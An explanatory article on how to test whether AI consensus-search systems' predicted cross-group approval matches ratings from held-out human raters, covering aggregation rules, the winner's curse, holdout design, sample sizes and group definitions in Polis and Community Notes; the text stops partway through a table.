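# Testing predicted cross-group approval with held-out human raters

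## What does a consensus-search system predict, and why check it with people?

Consensus search is a method for finding wording that people on different sides of a dispute can accept. A language model (an AI system that produces text) writes many candidate statements. A second model, the approval predictor, estimates how each person would rate each candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest predicted ratings. Researchers have tried the method with small groups in the UK discussing public policy, in a survey of US residents about abortion, and on the fact-checking notes that users of the social network X write for misleading posts.

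A consensus-search system maximizes predicted approval, the predictor's estimate before anyone has rated the statement. The method does not guarantee that this estimate will match measured approval, the ratings people later give.

### From opinions to a single statement

Much of the later work builds on a system from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The system's language model, Chinchilla, is long out of date, but the steps have changed little.

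Four or five people read a question, such as whether to ban smoking in the home, and each types a short opinion. The language model receives the question and opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The approval predictor then produces a number for each pairing of one person's opinion with one candidate, and the number is higher if that person seems more likely to agree. Five people and 16 candidates make 80 numbers. An aggregation rule, the formula that turns individual ratings into one score, combines the five numbers for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest score goes back to the group. People read and rate a candidate only at this stage, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

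Four people discussed the smoking question. The winning candidate statement proposed a ban in public places but not in the home, because the home is a private space. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the one who had asked for a ban everywhere somewhat disagreed. Without the selection step, the same language model produced a statement proposing a ban at home if children are present. One member agreed with that statement, two were neutral and one disagreed.

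Bakker and colleagues trained the predictor on pairs of statements that the same earlier participant had rated more than one point apart. Given that participant's opinion, the model learned to pick the statement he or she preferred. Its output therefore ranks the candidate statements for one person, but does not predict whether that person will tick "agree" or "somewhat agree".

Other systems follow the same outline with different components. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Habermas Machine. Its predictor ranks the candidate statements for each member. The members then critique the statement they get back, and the system runs again with their critiques added. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection step as a simulated election.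 As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, the machine infers people's preferences over the statements instead of asking for them.

De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, built a system that combines several proposed notes on a post into one. Its predictor receives only two numbers about each rater, and no written opinions. X's algorithm infers both numbers from past ratings. One is a viewpoint factor, which tends to track political leaning, and the other measures how readily the person rates notes as helpful. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used a general-purpose model instead of training a predictor. In a revised version of their study, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's survey answers on abortion and ratings of four statements, then asked it to predict that person's rating of a fifth.

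### How individual ratings become one score

Suppose that *n* people give a statement the ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The most familiar aggregation rule takes the mean, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. A system that maximizes the mean will put up with one furious member if the others are pleased enough. The opposite rule takes the minimum, so that a statement scores only as well as it does with the person who likes it least. Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions, a tool from economics, that runs from one to the other:

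$$W_\alpha=\Bigl(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\qquad(\alpha\neq 1,\ \alpha\ge 0)$$

The number α sets how heavily low ratings weigh. At α = 0 the formula is the mean. At α = 1, where the expression above breaks down, the *n*th root of the product of the ratings takes its place. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the minimum. Here are five invented people rating two invented statements on the seven-point scale:

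| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.60 | 5.12 | 4.47 | 2 |
| Statement B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 4.92 | 4 |

Four of the five people like statement A a lot and the fifth dislikes it, while nobody likes B very much. With the same ratings throughout, A leads by 0.6 of a point under the mean and narrowly at α = 1, but B is ahead by α = 2 and leads by two points under the minimum.

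All of these rules assume that a 6 from one person is worth as much as a 6 from another. Tessler and colleagues (2026) call that assumption questionable and note that it may favor members who overstate how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine avoids the assumption by using only rankings, which it combines with a ranked-choice voting rule called the Schulze method. With only two candidates, this is a majority vote, so A wins four to one regardless of how strongly the fifth person dislikes it.

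It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, product and minimum of predicted ratings, then asked people to rate the results. They found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating, and suspect that maximizing the mean already raises the lowest ratings. The predictor's training may also help explain the result. Training only on comparisons between two statements for the same person does little to put different people's scores on a common scale, which the minimum, unlike the mean, requires.

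When a dispute divides people into opposing groups, a rule can combine approval by group instead of by individual. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people in the US to rate AI answers to political questions, and computed a separate approval score for each side of each issue. To find the point of "maximum equal approval", they discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the sides. A simpler rule uses the group minimum, which is a statement's approval in the group that likes it least. If 90% of one side and 40% of the other approve, the group minimum is 40%, however many people the first side has. X's helpfulness score serves a similar purpose, since a note scores high only if people with different viewpoint factors rate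 it helpful.

### Agreement, quality, approval shares and win rates

Studies report several outcomes that sound alike, such as agreement and quality. The Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement with the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" When raters judge quality, they assess whether the text is clear, coherent and well justified, whatever they think of its position, so someone can give a statement 6 for quality and 2 for agreement without contradiction.

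Bakker and colleagues showed that people can agree less with a statement without clearly rating its quality differently. For some statements, they silently left out the opinions of one or two group members. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by 0.47 of a point on average, but their quality ratings differed by only 0.10, which is within the noise.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Stray and colleagues asked separately about approval, bias, fairness and inclusion of the rater's view, and found that the answers correlated strongly. Bakker and colleagues themselves worry that some people use "quality" as a proxy for agreement. But the participants in the US study were judging an AI system's answers, and approving of an answer is a weaker commitment than endorsing a statement as one's own position, so the correlation may not hold for endorsement. Separating quality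 from agreement is also useful in practice. *Agora* (2026), which presents a tool for teaching consensus-finding, warns in its scoring rubric that a line such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support and still deserve a low quality score.

The approval share is the percentage of people whose rating is at or above a cutoff, usually "somewhat agree". It ignores how strongly people feel, and it depends on how researchers treat neutral answers. In the table above, four out of five people approve of each statement. If the neutral ratings are dropped, as Bakker and colleagues do for their measure of consent, B rises to 100% and A stays at 80%.

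A win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer one statement to another. Some studies ask people to choose, while others work out the winner from ratings. Bakker and colleagues, for example, compared each group's mean ratings and excluded ties. Excluding ties can make a lead look larger. A system that wins 40 rounds, loses 10 and ties 50 would have a win rate of 80%.

More importantly, a win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. If everyone rates one statement 6 and another 5, the first wins every comparison by only one point. The real data show a similar pattern. The 2022 system won more than 70% of its comparisons with versions of Chinchilla that relied only on a prompt. On questions that divided the group, however, it produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, against 31.6% and 33.8% for the two prompted versions.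 That is an improvement of seven to nine percentage points, with overlapping margins of error.

In a study by De and colleagues, some participants gave two competing notes the same top rating, "helpful", but still picked the system's note 68.9% of the time when they had to choose. The preference may well be real, since a three-point scale is too coarse to register it. But forced choices can also produce winners when there is hardly any difference between the options. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a language model whose average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 on a ten-point scale, no more than chance would explain. When asked to pick, the model still chose winners, and often chose a different one when asked again. People may be more consistent than that model, but a win rate is still hard to interpret without the ratings.

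### Why a predicted score is not evidence of approval

A consensus-search system picks a statement because its predicted approval is high. Reporting that prediction as a result shows only that the search found a statement with high predicted approval.

The number would still be informative if the predictor made no mistakes, but even good predictors make them. Fish and colleagues tested theirs on ratings they had kept out of the prompt. It put 86.7% of pairs in the right order, and its average error was 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. That is respectable, and some of the error cancels out across many people, but it is larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two means in the table. Searching through many candidates makes the error worse, because the search tends to favor those that the predictor happens to overrate (the winner's curse).

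The errors may also be larger for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no model is likely ever to predict preferences perfectly, and that one trained on a homogeneous group may be less accurate for people outside it. Its predictions would then be least reliable for the dissenters whose approval is most in doubt.

The fact-checking study suggests how large the gap between predicted and measured approval could be. De and colleagues used only posts for which their model gave the new note a helpfulness score above 0.4, the threshold at which X displays a note. When computed from participants' ratings, the new notes' scores averaged 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best existing notes. The model therefore ranked the new notes correctly but overestimated their scores. Some of the shortfall may have come from the ratings themselves, since only about five people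 rated each note, and they were paid survey participants rather than X's own raters.

Some published results involve no human judgment of the generated text. In one test by Fish and colleagues, generated statements beat statements by the participants' peers 87.2% of the time on average score, but the participants never saw the generated statements, and the predictor supplied the ratings. A similar comparison by Bakker and colleagues, with real ratings, found a rate of 78%, though Fish and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. Fish and colleagues later tested their final statements with a fresh sample of people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) scores a statement by the probability a language model assigns to its wording, given a prompt for each participant, and uses the value for the participant it fits worst.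 This measure can rank search algorithms, but it doesn't show whether any participant would approve of the statement.

Only ratings from people can show whether the predicted approval is correct, and what those ratings show depends on four choices in the study's design. First, researchers choose which people, opinions and questions to hold out, meaning to exclude from both training and the selection of the statement. Second, they choose how to define the groups whose approval counts, whether by position on the issue, by party or by patterns in past ratings. Third, they choose what to compare the system with. A system that beats a plain prompted model may still lose to a human baseline, a text that people wrote, and only an ablation, a test that removes one part of the system, can show whether the approval predictor contributed anything. Fourth, they choose who rates the statement. Member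 raters judge a statement written from their own opinions, so their ratings can show whether it satisfies the group it was meant for. Testing whether it appeals to anyone else requires held-out raters, whose opinions and ratings were not used to train the system or to write or choose the statement.

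## What must be held out for a test to count?

An approval predictor that has already been given a person's rating of a statement can repeat it without having learned anything about the person. Researchers therefore test a predictor on material that is new to it, and a good result applies only to cases that are new in the same way. The kinds of holdout below are ordered only roughly from weak to strong, because one study can combine several of them and because predicting familiar people's ratings on new topics is not clearly easier than predicting new people's ratings on familiar topics.

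### From one rating to a whole population

The easiest test hides single ratings, as Fish and colleagues did with one of each person's five. A good score shows that the predictor can fill in a missing rating when it has plenty of other information about the person. A predictor could also score well just by learning which statements are popular, so they looked separately at pairs of people who had rated the same statement differently. The predictor put 83.3% of those pairs in the right order. However, the five statements each took a different position on abortion, so the test doesn't show how well the predictor can distinguish the near-identical candidates that a search produces.

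A harder test withholds whole statements and all their ratings, so the predictor must rely on the wording alone. On posts that were new to it, De and colleagues' predictor picked the note with the best score from real ratings 70% of the time. Passing this kind of test does not show that a predictor can handle an unfamiliar subject, because its training may have included other statements about the same dispute.

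Holding out individual questions is not enough if similar questions remain in the training set. The question set that Bakker and colleagues generated contained 25 questions about food taxes alone, and a predictor trained on "Should there be a tax on junk food?" has an advantage on the other 24. They therefore grouped their questions by similarity into 110 topics and kept some topics out of training altogether. They then compared results on 302 questions from new topics with results on 300 new questions from familiar ones, and the system's lead over human-written opinions hardly changed (76% against 78%). Because all the questions came from the same moment in British politics, this comparison does not test whether the results would hold over time.

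Ratings change over time as news breaks and people change their minds, and a random split hides this by mixing old and new ratings. De and colleagues trained on the oldest 80% of their ratings and tested on the newest 10%, so their predictor was not trained on any ratings from the test period. The predictor needed each rater's history, so the test cannot show how well it would work for new raters.

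To test whether predictions hold for new people, a study has to hold out raters, and it can do so to different degrees. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, so the predictor had to work from strangers' written opinions, but those opinions still helped to shape the statements. Fish and colleagues went further and showed their final statements to 100 new people who had contributed nothing. Success with new people shows that a method doesn't depend on particular individuals, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of people if the new raters come from the same source as the old ones.

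The most demanding holdout removes a whole group from the training data, such as the supporters of one party or the residents of one region. Bakker and colleagues held out only individuals. Their evaluation groups consisted entirely of new people, but everyone lived in the UK and was recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, as in training, and the researchers warn that this limits how far the findings generalize. Even if a predictor succeeded with a withheld group, the result would apply only to groups that differ from its training data to a similar degree.

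### Why the winning statement disappoints

A predictor can pass all of these tests on ordinary statements and still overstate approval of the statement it selects. In an invented example, it selects from 16 candidates, the number Bakker and colleagues used. The candidates' true approval averages 60%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. The predictor's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. True approval and the errors are both normally distributed, and the errors are independent of each other and of true approval.

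Predictions vary more than true approval does, because they also contain the errors. Their standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same figure in its model of the problem. The winner's predicted approval is therefore about 60 + 1.77 × 11.2, or 80%.

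How much of that 20-point lead is real? The share equals the true variance divided by the total variance:

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+10^2}=\frac{25}{125}=0.2$$

Only a fifth of the lead, 4 points, reflects better wording. The winning statement truly stands at about 64%, and the other 16 points are luck. A larger search makes the discrepancy worse:

| Candidates | Predicted approval of the winner | Its true approval | True approval of the best candidate |
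|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| 16 | 80% | 64% | 69% |
| 100 | 88% | 66% | 73% |

De and colleagues generated 100 candidates for each post. In the invented case, going from 16 candidates to 100 raises predicted approval by about 8 points but true approval by less than 2.

The search is still worth doing, because 64% is better than the 60% that a random candidate would get. Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision may be sensible even though its estimated value shouldn't be taken at face value. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of loss. With 16 candidates, the prediction exceeds the winner's own approval by 16 points, which misleads anyone who reads the prediction as a result. The predictor's errors also leave the group with a winner 5 points below the best candidate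 available.

Decision analysts call the same effect the "optimizer's curse." *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, which the explainer *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and the pattern held in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the paper's simulations. In consensus search, the candidates' true values are probably close together because one language model writes them all from the same few opinions, so the overestimate is probably large.

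This also explains why good accuracy on ordinary statements does not carry over to similar candidates. Suppose ordinary statements range from popular to hated, with a standard deviation of 20 points in true approval. A predictor with the same 10-point errors would have a correlation of 0.89 between predicted and true approval. Among the 16 similar candidates, where the standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.45. The predictor's errors are the same size in both cases, but among the candidates they are larger than the differences it has to detect.

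Hu and Tang measured something similar when they had language models rewrite their own instructions. They kept whichever of four rewrites scored best on a small test, and checked every rewrite on 600 further questions. When the small test had 16 questions, the winner's advantage over the average rewrite on the 600 questions was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on the small test.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which can correct a prediction without asking any raters. Here, these methods would pull each prediction toward the average and lower the 80% to 64%. But the correction depends on knowing how much the candidates truly differ. Someone who assumed they differ as much as ordinary statements do would treat four-fifths of the lead over the average as real and report 76%. A search may also find wording that is rare in the training data, where the predictor's errors are larger,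 and a large error in a candidate's favor makes it more likely to win.

De and colleagues used predicted scores to choose the prompt, the best candidate, and the posts that went into the experiment. They report that their model's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that ratings occurred about as often as predicted. The winning notes still scored lower than the model predicted, as expected after that much selection.

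New ratings remove the bias because the lucky error that helped the statement win does not affect how the next hundred people rate it. Their ratings are noisy too, but the noise is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias of the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a test also needs a large amount of new data.

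The remedy works only if nobody uses the new ratings for another round of selection. If people rate five finished statements and the researchers report the most popular one, the winner's curse returns. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the raters, choosing a statement with one half and estimating its approval with the other. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. Reusing a test set has the same effect more slowly. Hu and Tang's systems tested each new round of rewrites on the same questions. By the end, the score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

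### Members or outsiders?

Fresh ratings can come from the same group members whose opinions were used to select the statement, provided that the system chooses the statement before anyone rates it. Because those ratings played no part in the selection, they can show that a prediction was too high.

Group members are also the right judges of a statement written for them. Earlier work on summarizing opinions often asked third parties whether a summary made sense given the opinions, and Bakker and colleagues object that this leaves out the people whose agreement matters. An outsider can check whether a compromise on smoking mentions the home, but can't say whether it is acceptable to the member who wanted a ban everywhere.

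Members took part in the process that produced the statement, which may affect how they rate it. Sessions in the 2022 study lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and the first group of participants in the abortion study spent a median of 26 minutes writing. People who have put in that much work may want it to have been useful, or may favor a text that contains their own points. They may also judge the text more strictly, having just thought through what they believe. In the Habermas Machine experiments, members had read and criticized an earlier draft before they judged the revised statement, so a high rating may be partly due to the system having taken up their criticism.

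A good baseline controls for much of this. If the same members rate the system's statement and a rival text in random order, without knowing which is which, any general generosity raises both ratings and cancels out when they are compared. A lead over a baseline is therefore safer evidence than a high approval share. This protection is weaker when only one text draws on the members' opinions, because their attachment to their own points then favors that text.

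Held-out raters have no attachment to the statement and no memory of its drafts, but they may read less carefully. Lower approval from them is not necessarily evidence against the system, because a statement that fits its group closely should lose some support outside it. Even within the groups in the 2022 study, members whose opinions the researchers had left out agreed less.

To measure how much of a statement's lead is lost among outsiders, a study would have members and outsiders judge the same statements and baselines, and recruit both groups from the same population. Otherwise, a difference between their ratings could come from the fit of the statement, the members' investment or different politics. A lead that holds among outsiders suggests that the wording has broad appeal. If the lead exists only among members, the system may still be useful to a housing cooperative settling its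 own rules, but the result is poor support for presenting the statement as common ground for a country.

### How many raters, statements and groups?

When a study finds a lead, the result comes from particular people reading particular statements. To generalize to other people and other questions, researchers have to treat both as samples. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, showed that ignoring either source of variation can bias an analysis substantially. Their solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect together with random effects, the amounts by which individual raters and items differ from that average.

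Suppose that *p* people each rate a system's statement and a baseline on each of *q* questions. Call the difference between the two ratings the lead. Some people like the system's style more than others do, and the system handles some questions better than others. The uncertainty of the average lead, its standard error (SE), then has three parts:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{p}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{q}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{pq}$$

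The three σs are the standard deviations of the lead across raters, of the lead across questions, and of the remaining variation. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 point on a seven-point scale. With 100 people and 8 questions, the standard error is 0.19. An analysis that treats the 8 questions as the only ones of interest drops the middle term and gives 0.06, so it will show "significant" differences that other questions would not reproduce. Recruiting 1,000 people instead of 100 only lowers the standard error to 0.18, while keeping the 100 people and using 40 questions lowers it to 0.09.

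Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the same point about statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. With few items, power levels off below 100% no matter how many participants take part. If a study has 300 participants and 10 items, or the reverse, adding 10 to the smaller number will usually help more than adding 10 to the larger.

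Raters don't each have to judge every item. If 30 people give 15 responses each, they can all judge the same 15 items, or each can judge a different 15, for a total of 450. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise of three sets of 10 people, each with its own 15 items. Similarly, De and colleagues gave each participant 12 posts chosen at random from a set of 100.

The correction can be large. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* applied it to brain-imaging data and often cut standardized effects by half or more. Studies of consensus search have used mixed models, though not always complete ones. Bakker and colleagues fitted a "maximal" model, which includes every random effect that the design supports. De and colleagues' model of the helpfulness ratings let average ratings vary by rater and by post, but it did not let the new notes' lead vary in the same way. The formula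 above depends on that variation. This objection applies less to their separate analysis of forced choices, because each choice is already a comparison between the two notes.

A mixed model can't correct for a skewed choice of questions. The research blog Data Colada criticizes methods papers for implicitly assuming that any set of experimental materials is a representative sample. De and colleagues kept only posts on which their predictor favored the new note over the best existing one, so their result applies only to posts of that kind.

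Groups create a further complication. Five members who rate the same statement do not provide five independent pieces of evidence about the system, since a clumsy statement will disappoint all of them together. *Analysis of Group Randomized Trials with Multiple Binary Endpoints* explains the consequence for medical and public-health trials: ignoring the correlation within groups leaves the estimated effect unchanged but distorts its margin of error. The usual correction is the design effect,

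$$1+(M-1)\times\mathrm{ICC}$$

where *M* is the average group size and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how alike the responses within a group are. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault*, a review that included trials assigning whole schools to a program, assumed an ICC of 0.10 where a trial had not reported one. At that value, 500 people in groups of five carry as much information as about 357 independent people. At 0.30 the figure is about 227. If members rate both the system's statement and a baseline, the ICC that matters is that of their leads.

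The safest approach is to compute one result per group and use the number of groups, not people, as the sample size. Bakker and colleagues did this for their win rates. Hemming et al. (2025), in *Guidelines for the content of statistical analysis plans in clinical trials*, add that studies with fewer than about 40 groups usually need a small-sample correction. With only one group per system, no correction can separate the system's effect from the peculiarities of the group. Held-out raters don't solve this problem, because even a thousand outsiders judging one discussion group's statement provide a precise measurement of only that statement.

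Studies that report approval separately for opposing sides also need enough raters on each side. If 60% of a sample of 20 approve, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. It is about 10 points with 100 raters and 5 with 400. The fact-checking experiment had roughly five raters per note, or two or three on each side, which is enough to contribute to an average over 100 posts but not to judge any one note. Small samples also tend to lower the group minimum, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures.

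Comparing two systems takes even more data. Suppose one system gets every member to agree in 33% of rounds and another in 41%, a difference about the size of the gain in the 2022 study. If different groups test each system, it takes about 570 independent rounds per system to detect that difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. Having the same groups judge both systems usually reduces that number.

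### Deciding the analysis before seeing the ratings

Selection can also happen in the analysis. Researchers choose whether to count neutral answers, whether to exclude ties or split them, whether to report the mean or the minimum, and whose ratings to trust. Fish and colleagues point out that the 2022 study discarded a third of its participants because their repeated ratings were inconsistent, whereas their own study removed only a few people. Either policy is defensible, but someone who tries several analyses and keeps the most favorable result has chosen the best of several noisy estimates, much as the search does with candidate statements.

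A plan registered in advance removes that freedom. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an updated reporting guideline for randomized trials, has a checklist of items to report, including the name of the registry, the date of registration, and where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. Researchers testing consensus search would also need to fix the version of the predictor, the aggregation rule, the definition of the groups, the baseline, and the cutoff for approval in advance. They should also state which comparison is the main one, and how many groups and questions they will use before they stop.

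Hu and Tang's work shows why the effort is worthwhile. In their exploratory runs, some systems got worse while their logs recorded progress. They then registered and ran a larger study, in which the decline did not reappear. It confirmed that scores on a small, reused test set were too high, but supported their other hypotheses only in part or not at all.

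## How are the groups defined, and can the definition change the result?

Researchers who register the group minimum as their main outcome also have to specify the groups. That choice can change which statement wins, even if the ratings stay the same. Some studies group people by the positions they report. Others infer the groups from past votes or ratings, as do the discussion platform Polis and X's fact-checking program, Community Notes.

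### Groups that people declare

The obvious way to divide a small discussion group is by members' positions on the question they are discussing. If the question is whether to ban smoking, members state their position at the start, and supporters and opponents become the two sides. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a study of vague wording in group statements, counts only discussion groups with at least one supporter and one opponent, because a group that agreed from the start can't show whether opinions changed.

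Such sides match the dispute exactly, but they are tiny. If a group of five splits four to one, approval on the smaller side is either 0% or 100%, so one person can reduce the group minimum to zero. The sides also change with every question. Someone can be in the majority on smoking and alone on food taxes, so a high average over many questions doesn't show that any stable section of the public is satisfied.

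Grouping people by self-reported party gives larger groups that stay the same across questions, but many people are neither Democrats nor Republicans. In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, 24% called themselves independents and another 5% named a different party or none, so a score based on the lower of the two parties' approval ratings would ignore more than a quarter of the sample.

Organizers can also fix the segments in advance. On Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, the segments in a peacebuilding project might be Israelis and Palestinians, as Blair, de Raaij and colleagues explain in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026). A comment's score is its lowest approval in any segment. This works when the segments are the parties to the conflict. Age bands and regions often aren't, so scoring by them can hide disagreement between those parties.

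An invented example shows how. Of 100 raters, 60 are on the left and 40 on the right. Statement A wins over 90% of the left and 40% of the right, and statement B 65% and 60%. Now split the same raters by age instead, and suppose that each age band has the same party mix and that younger and older members of a party rate alike:

| | Left | Right | All raters | Minimum by party | Younger | Older | Minimum by age |
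|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Statement B | 65% | 60% | 63% | 60% | 63% | 63% | 63% |

A has the higher mean approval, 70 to 63, but B has the higher minimum when raters are grouped by party, 60 to 40. When raters are grouped by age, A is higher on both measures, because approval in every age band matches approval in the whole sample and the minimum therefore equals the mean.

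This can happen even if the age bands don't have the same political mix. If the younger band is 70% left-wing and the older band 50%, A's minimum is 65% and B's is 62.5%, so A still wins. B overtakes A only when some group is less than about 44% left-wing. A study that reports strong approval "in every age group and region" may therefore have found a statement that one party dislikes everywhere.

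Neither statement is the wrong answer, but anyone claiming common ground first has to show that the groups disagree. An easy check is to compare the groups' ratings of ordinary statements, such as the opinions participants wrote before the search began. If the groups rate those alike, a high score from the lowest-rating group is no better evidence of common ground than a high mean.

### Groups inferred from votes

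Polis groups participants by how they vote, so nobody has to state a party or an age. People write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on comments by others. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes an opinion group as a subset of participants who tend to agree with each other. To find these groups, the software fills in each missing vote with the comment's average vote, compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, and runs a clustering algorithm that groups nearby participants.

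Polis then scores each comment by its group-informed consensus. If *A*₉ people in group *g* agree with a comment and *V*₉ people in that group vote on it, the score over *K* groups is

$$\prod_{g=1}^{K}\frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}$$

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group agrees. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they matter less as votes come in. Because the formula multiplies the fractions, a comment can score low if most of one group disagrees with it, even when nearly everyone in the other groups agrees. With left and right as the groups, statement A scores 0.36 and statement B 0.38, a much smaller lead for B than under the group minimum.

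Multiplying the groups' approval rates and taking the minimum can also favor different splits of support. Blair and colleagues give an example in which 60 approvals are divided between a group of 70 people and a group of 30. The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, with 42 approvals from the large group and 18 from the small one. Without the added 1 and 2, that split gives a product of 0.36. The product rises to 0.43 if 30 people approve in each group, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. So the minimum favors equal approval rates, while the product favors equal numbers of approvals. In the two-group Polis data that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* examined, the two scores tracked each other closely, so the choice may rarely matter there. It matters more when one group is much larger than the other. Products from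 different studies also aren't comparable unless the number of groups is the same. If 60% of every group supports a statement, the product is about 0.36 with two groups and 0.08 with five.

The clustering is a bigger worry, because the score can vary significantly with the groups, as the Computational Democracy Project warns in *Group Informed Consensus*. Blair and colleagues found an example in approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they found acceptable. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval, with supporters across the political range. When the researchers ran the Polis method on these ballots, it ranked him 11th of 12 candidates and put a candidate with lower approval and less varied supporters first. Bayrou ranked low because the clusters happened to divide voters in a way that left him with weak support in at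 least one of them.

Missing votes make the clusters less reliable. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from complete ballots and compared the new rankings with the originals. The Polis ranking got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. When they deleted votes in the pattern that Polis's method of choosing comments would produce, the ranking at low voting rates tended to run opposite to the original. Participants in public Polis datasets typically cast only about 15% of the possible votes, so the test covers the conditions under which people use Polis. The live system's rankings may be steadier, because it updates its clusters as votes arrive, while the researchers clustered once at the end.

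Their alternative uses many groupings of the voters instead of one. To score a comment, the method divides the voters into those who approve and those who don't approve of each other comment, computes a score for each division, and averages the results. In one version, this average measures how often the people who approve of a comment disagree with each other about the other comments. Bayrou came first under this measure, and the rankings stayed fairly stable when votes were missing.

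Defining groups by clustering votes can also be circular. If votes on a statement help define the groups used to judge it, a divisive statement partly creates the division that makes it fail. Researchers testing consensus search can avoid this by defining the groups from votes on other statements and fixing them before anyone rates the new one.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes doesn't sort raters into groups. It places each rater and each note on a line, and the position on that line is the viewpoint factor. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring model while working at Twitter, as X was then called; Birdwatch was the program's original name. The model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

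$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the leniency of this rater, who may call more or fewer notes helpful than others do.
- *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is the rater's viewpoint factor times the note's. It raises the prediction when the two are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is the helpfulness that the other terms leave unexplained.

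The intercept is the note's helpfulness score. In the 2022 version, a note appeared under the post if its intercept was at least 0.40, and counted as "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. An intercept of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of raters approved of the note.

The software knows none of these numbers in advance. It looks for the values that make the following sum as small as possible:

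$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i\Bigl(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Bigr)+\lambda_f\Bigl(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Bigr)$$

The first part grows with every wrong prediction. The rest is regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from shifting the model's estimates too far. Wojcik and colleagues set λᵢ to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size. The model therefore uses viewpoint to account for a note's good ratings where it can, and raises the intercept only for praise that viewpoint can't explain.

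A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose that raters on one side have a factor of +1 and those on the other −1, and that μ and leniency together predict a rating of 0.5 for everyone. A helpful rating is then 0.5 higher than expected, and the note's intercept and factor have to make up the difference. Here are three notes with ten ratings each, with the raters' own numbers held fixed:

| Ratings | Share helpful | Passes an 84% vote | Note's factor | Note's intercept | Passes 0.40 |
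|---|---|---|---|---|---|
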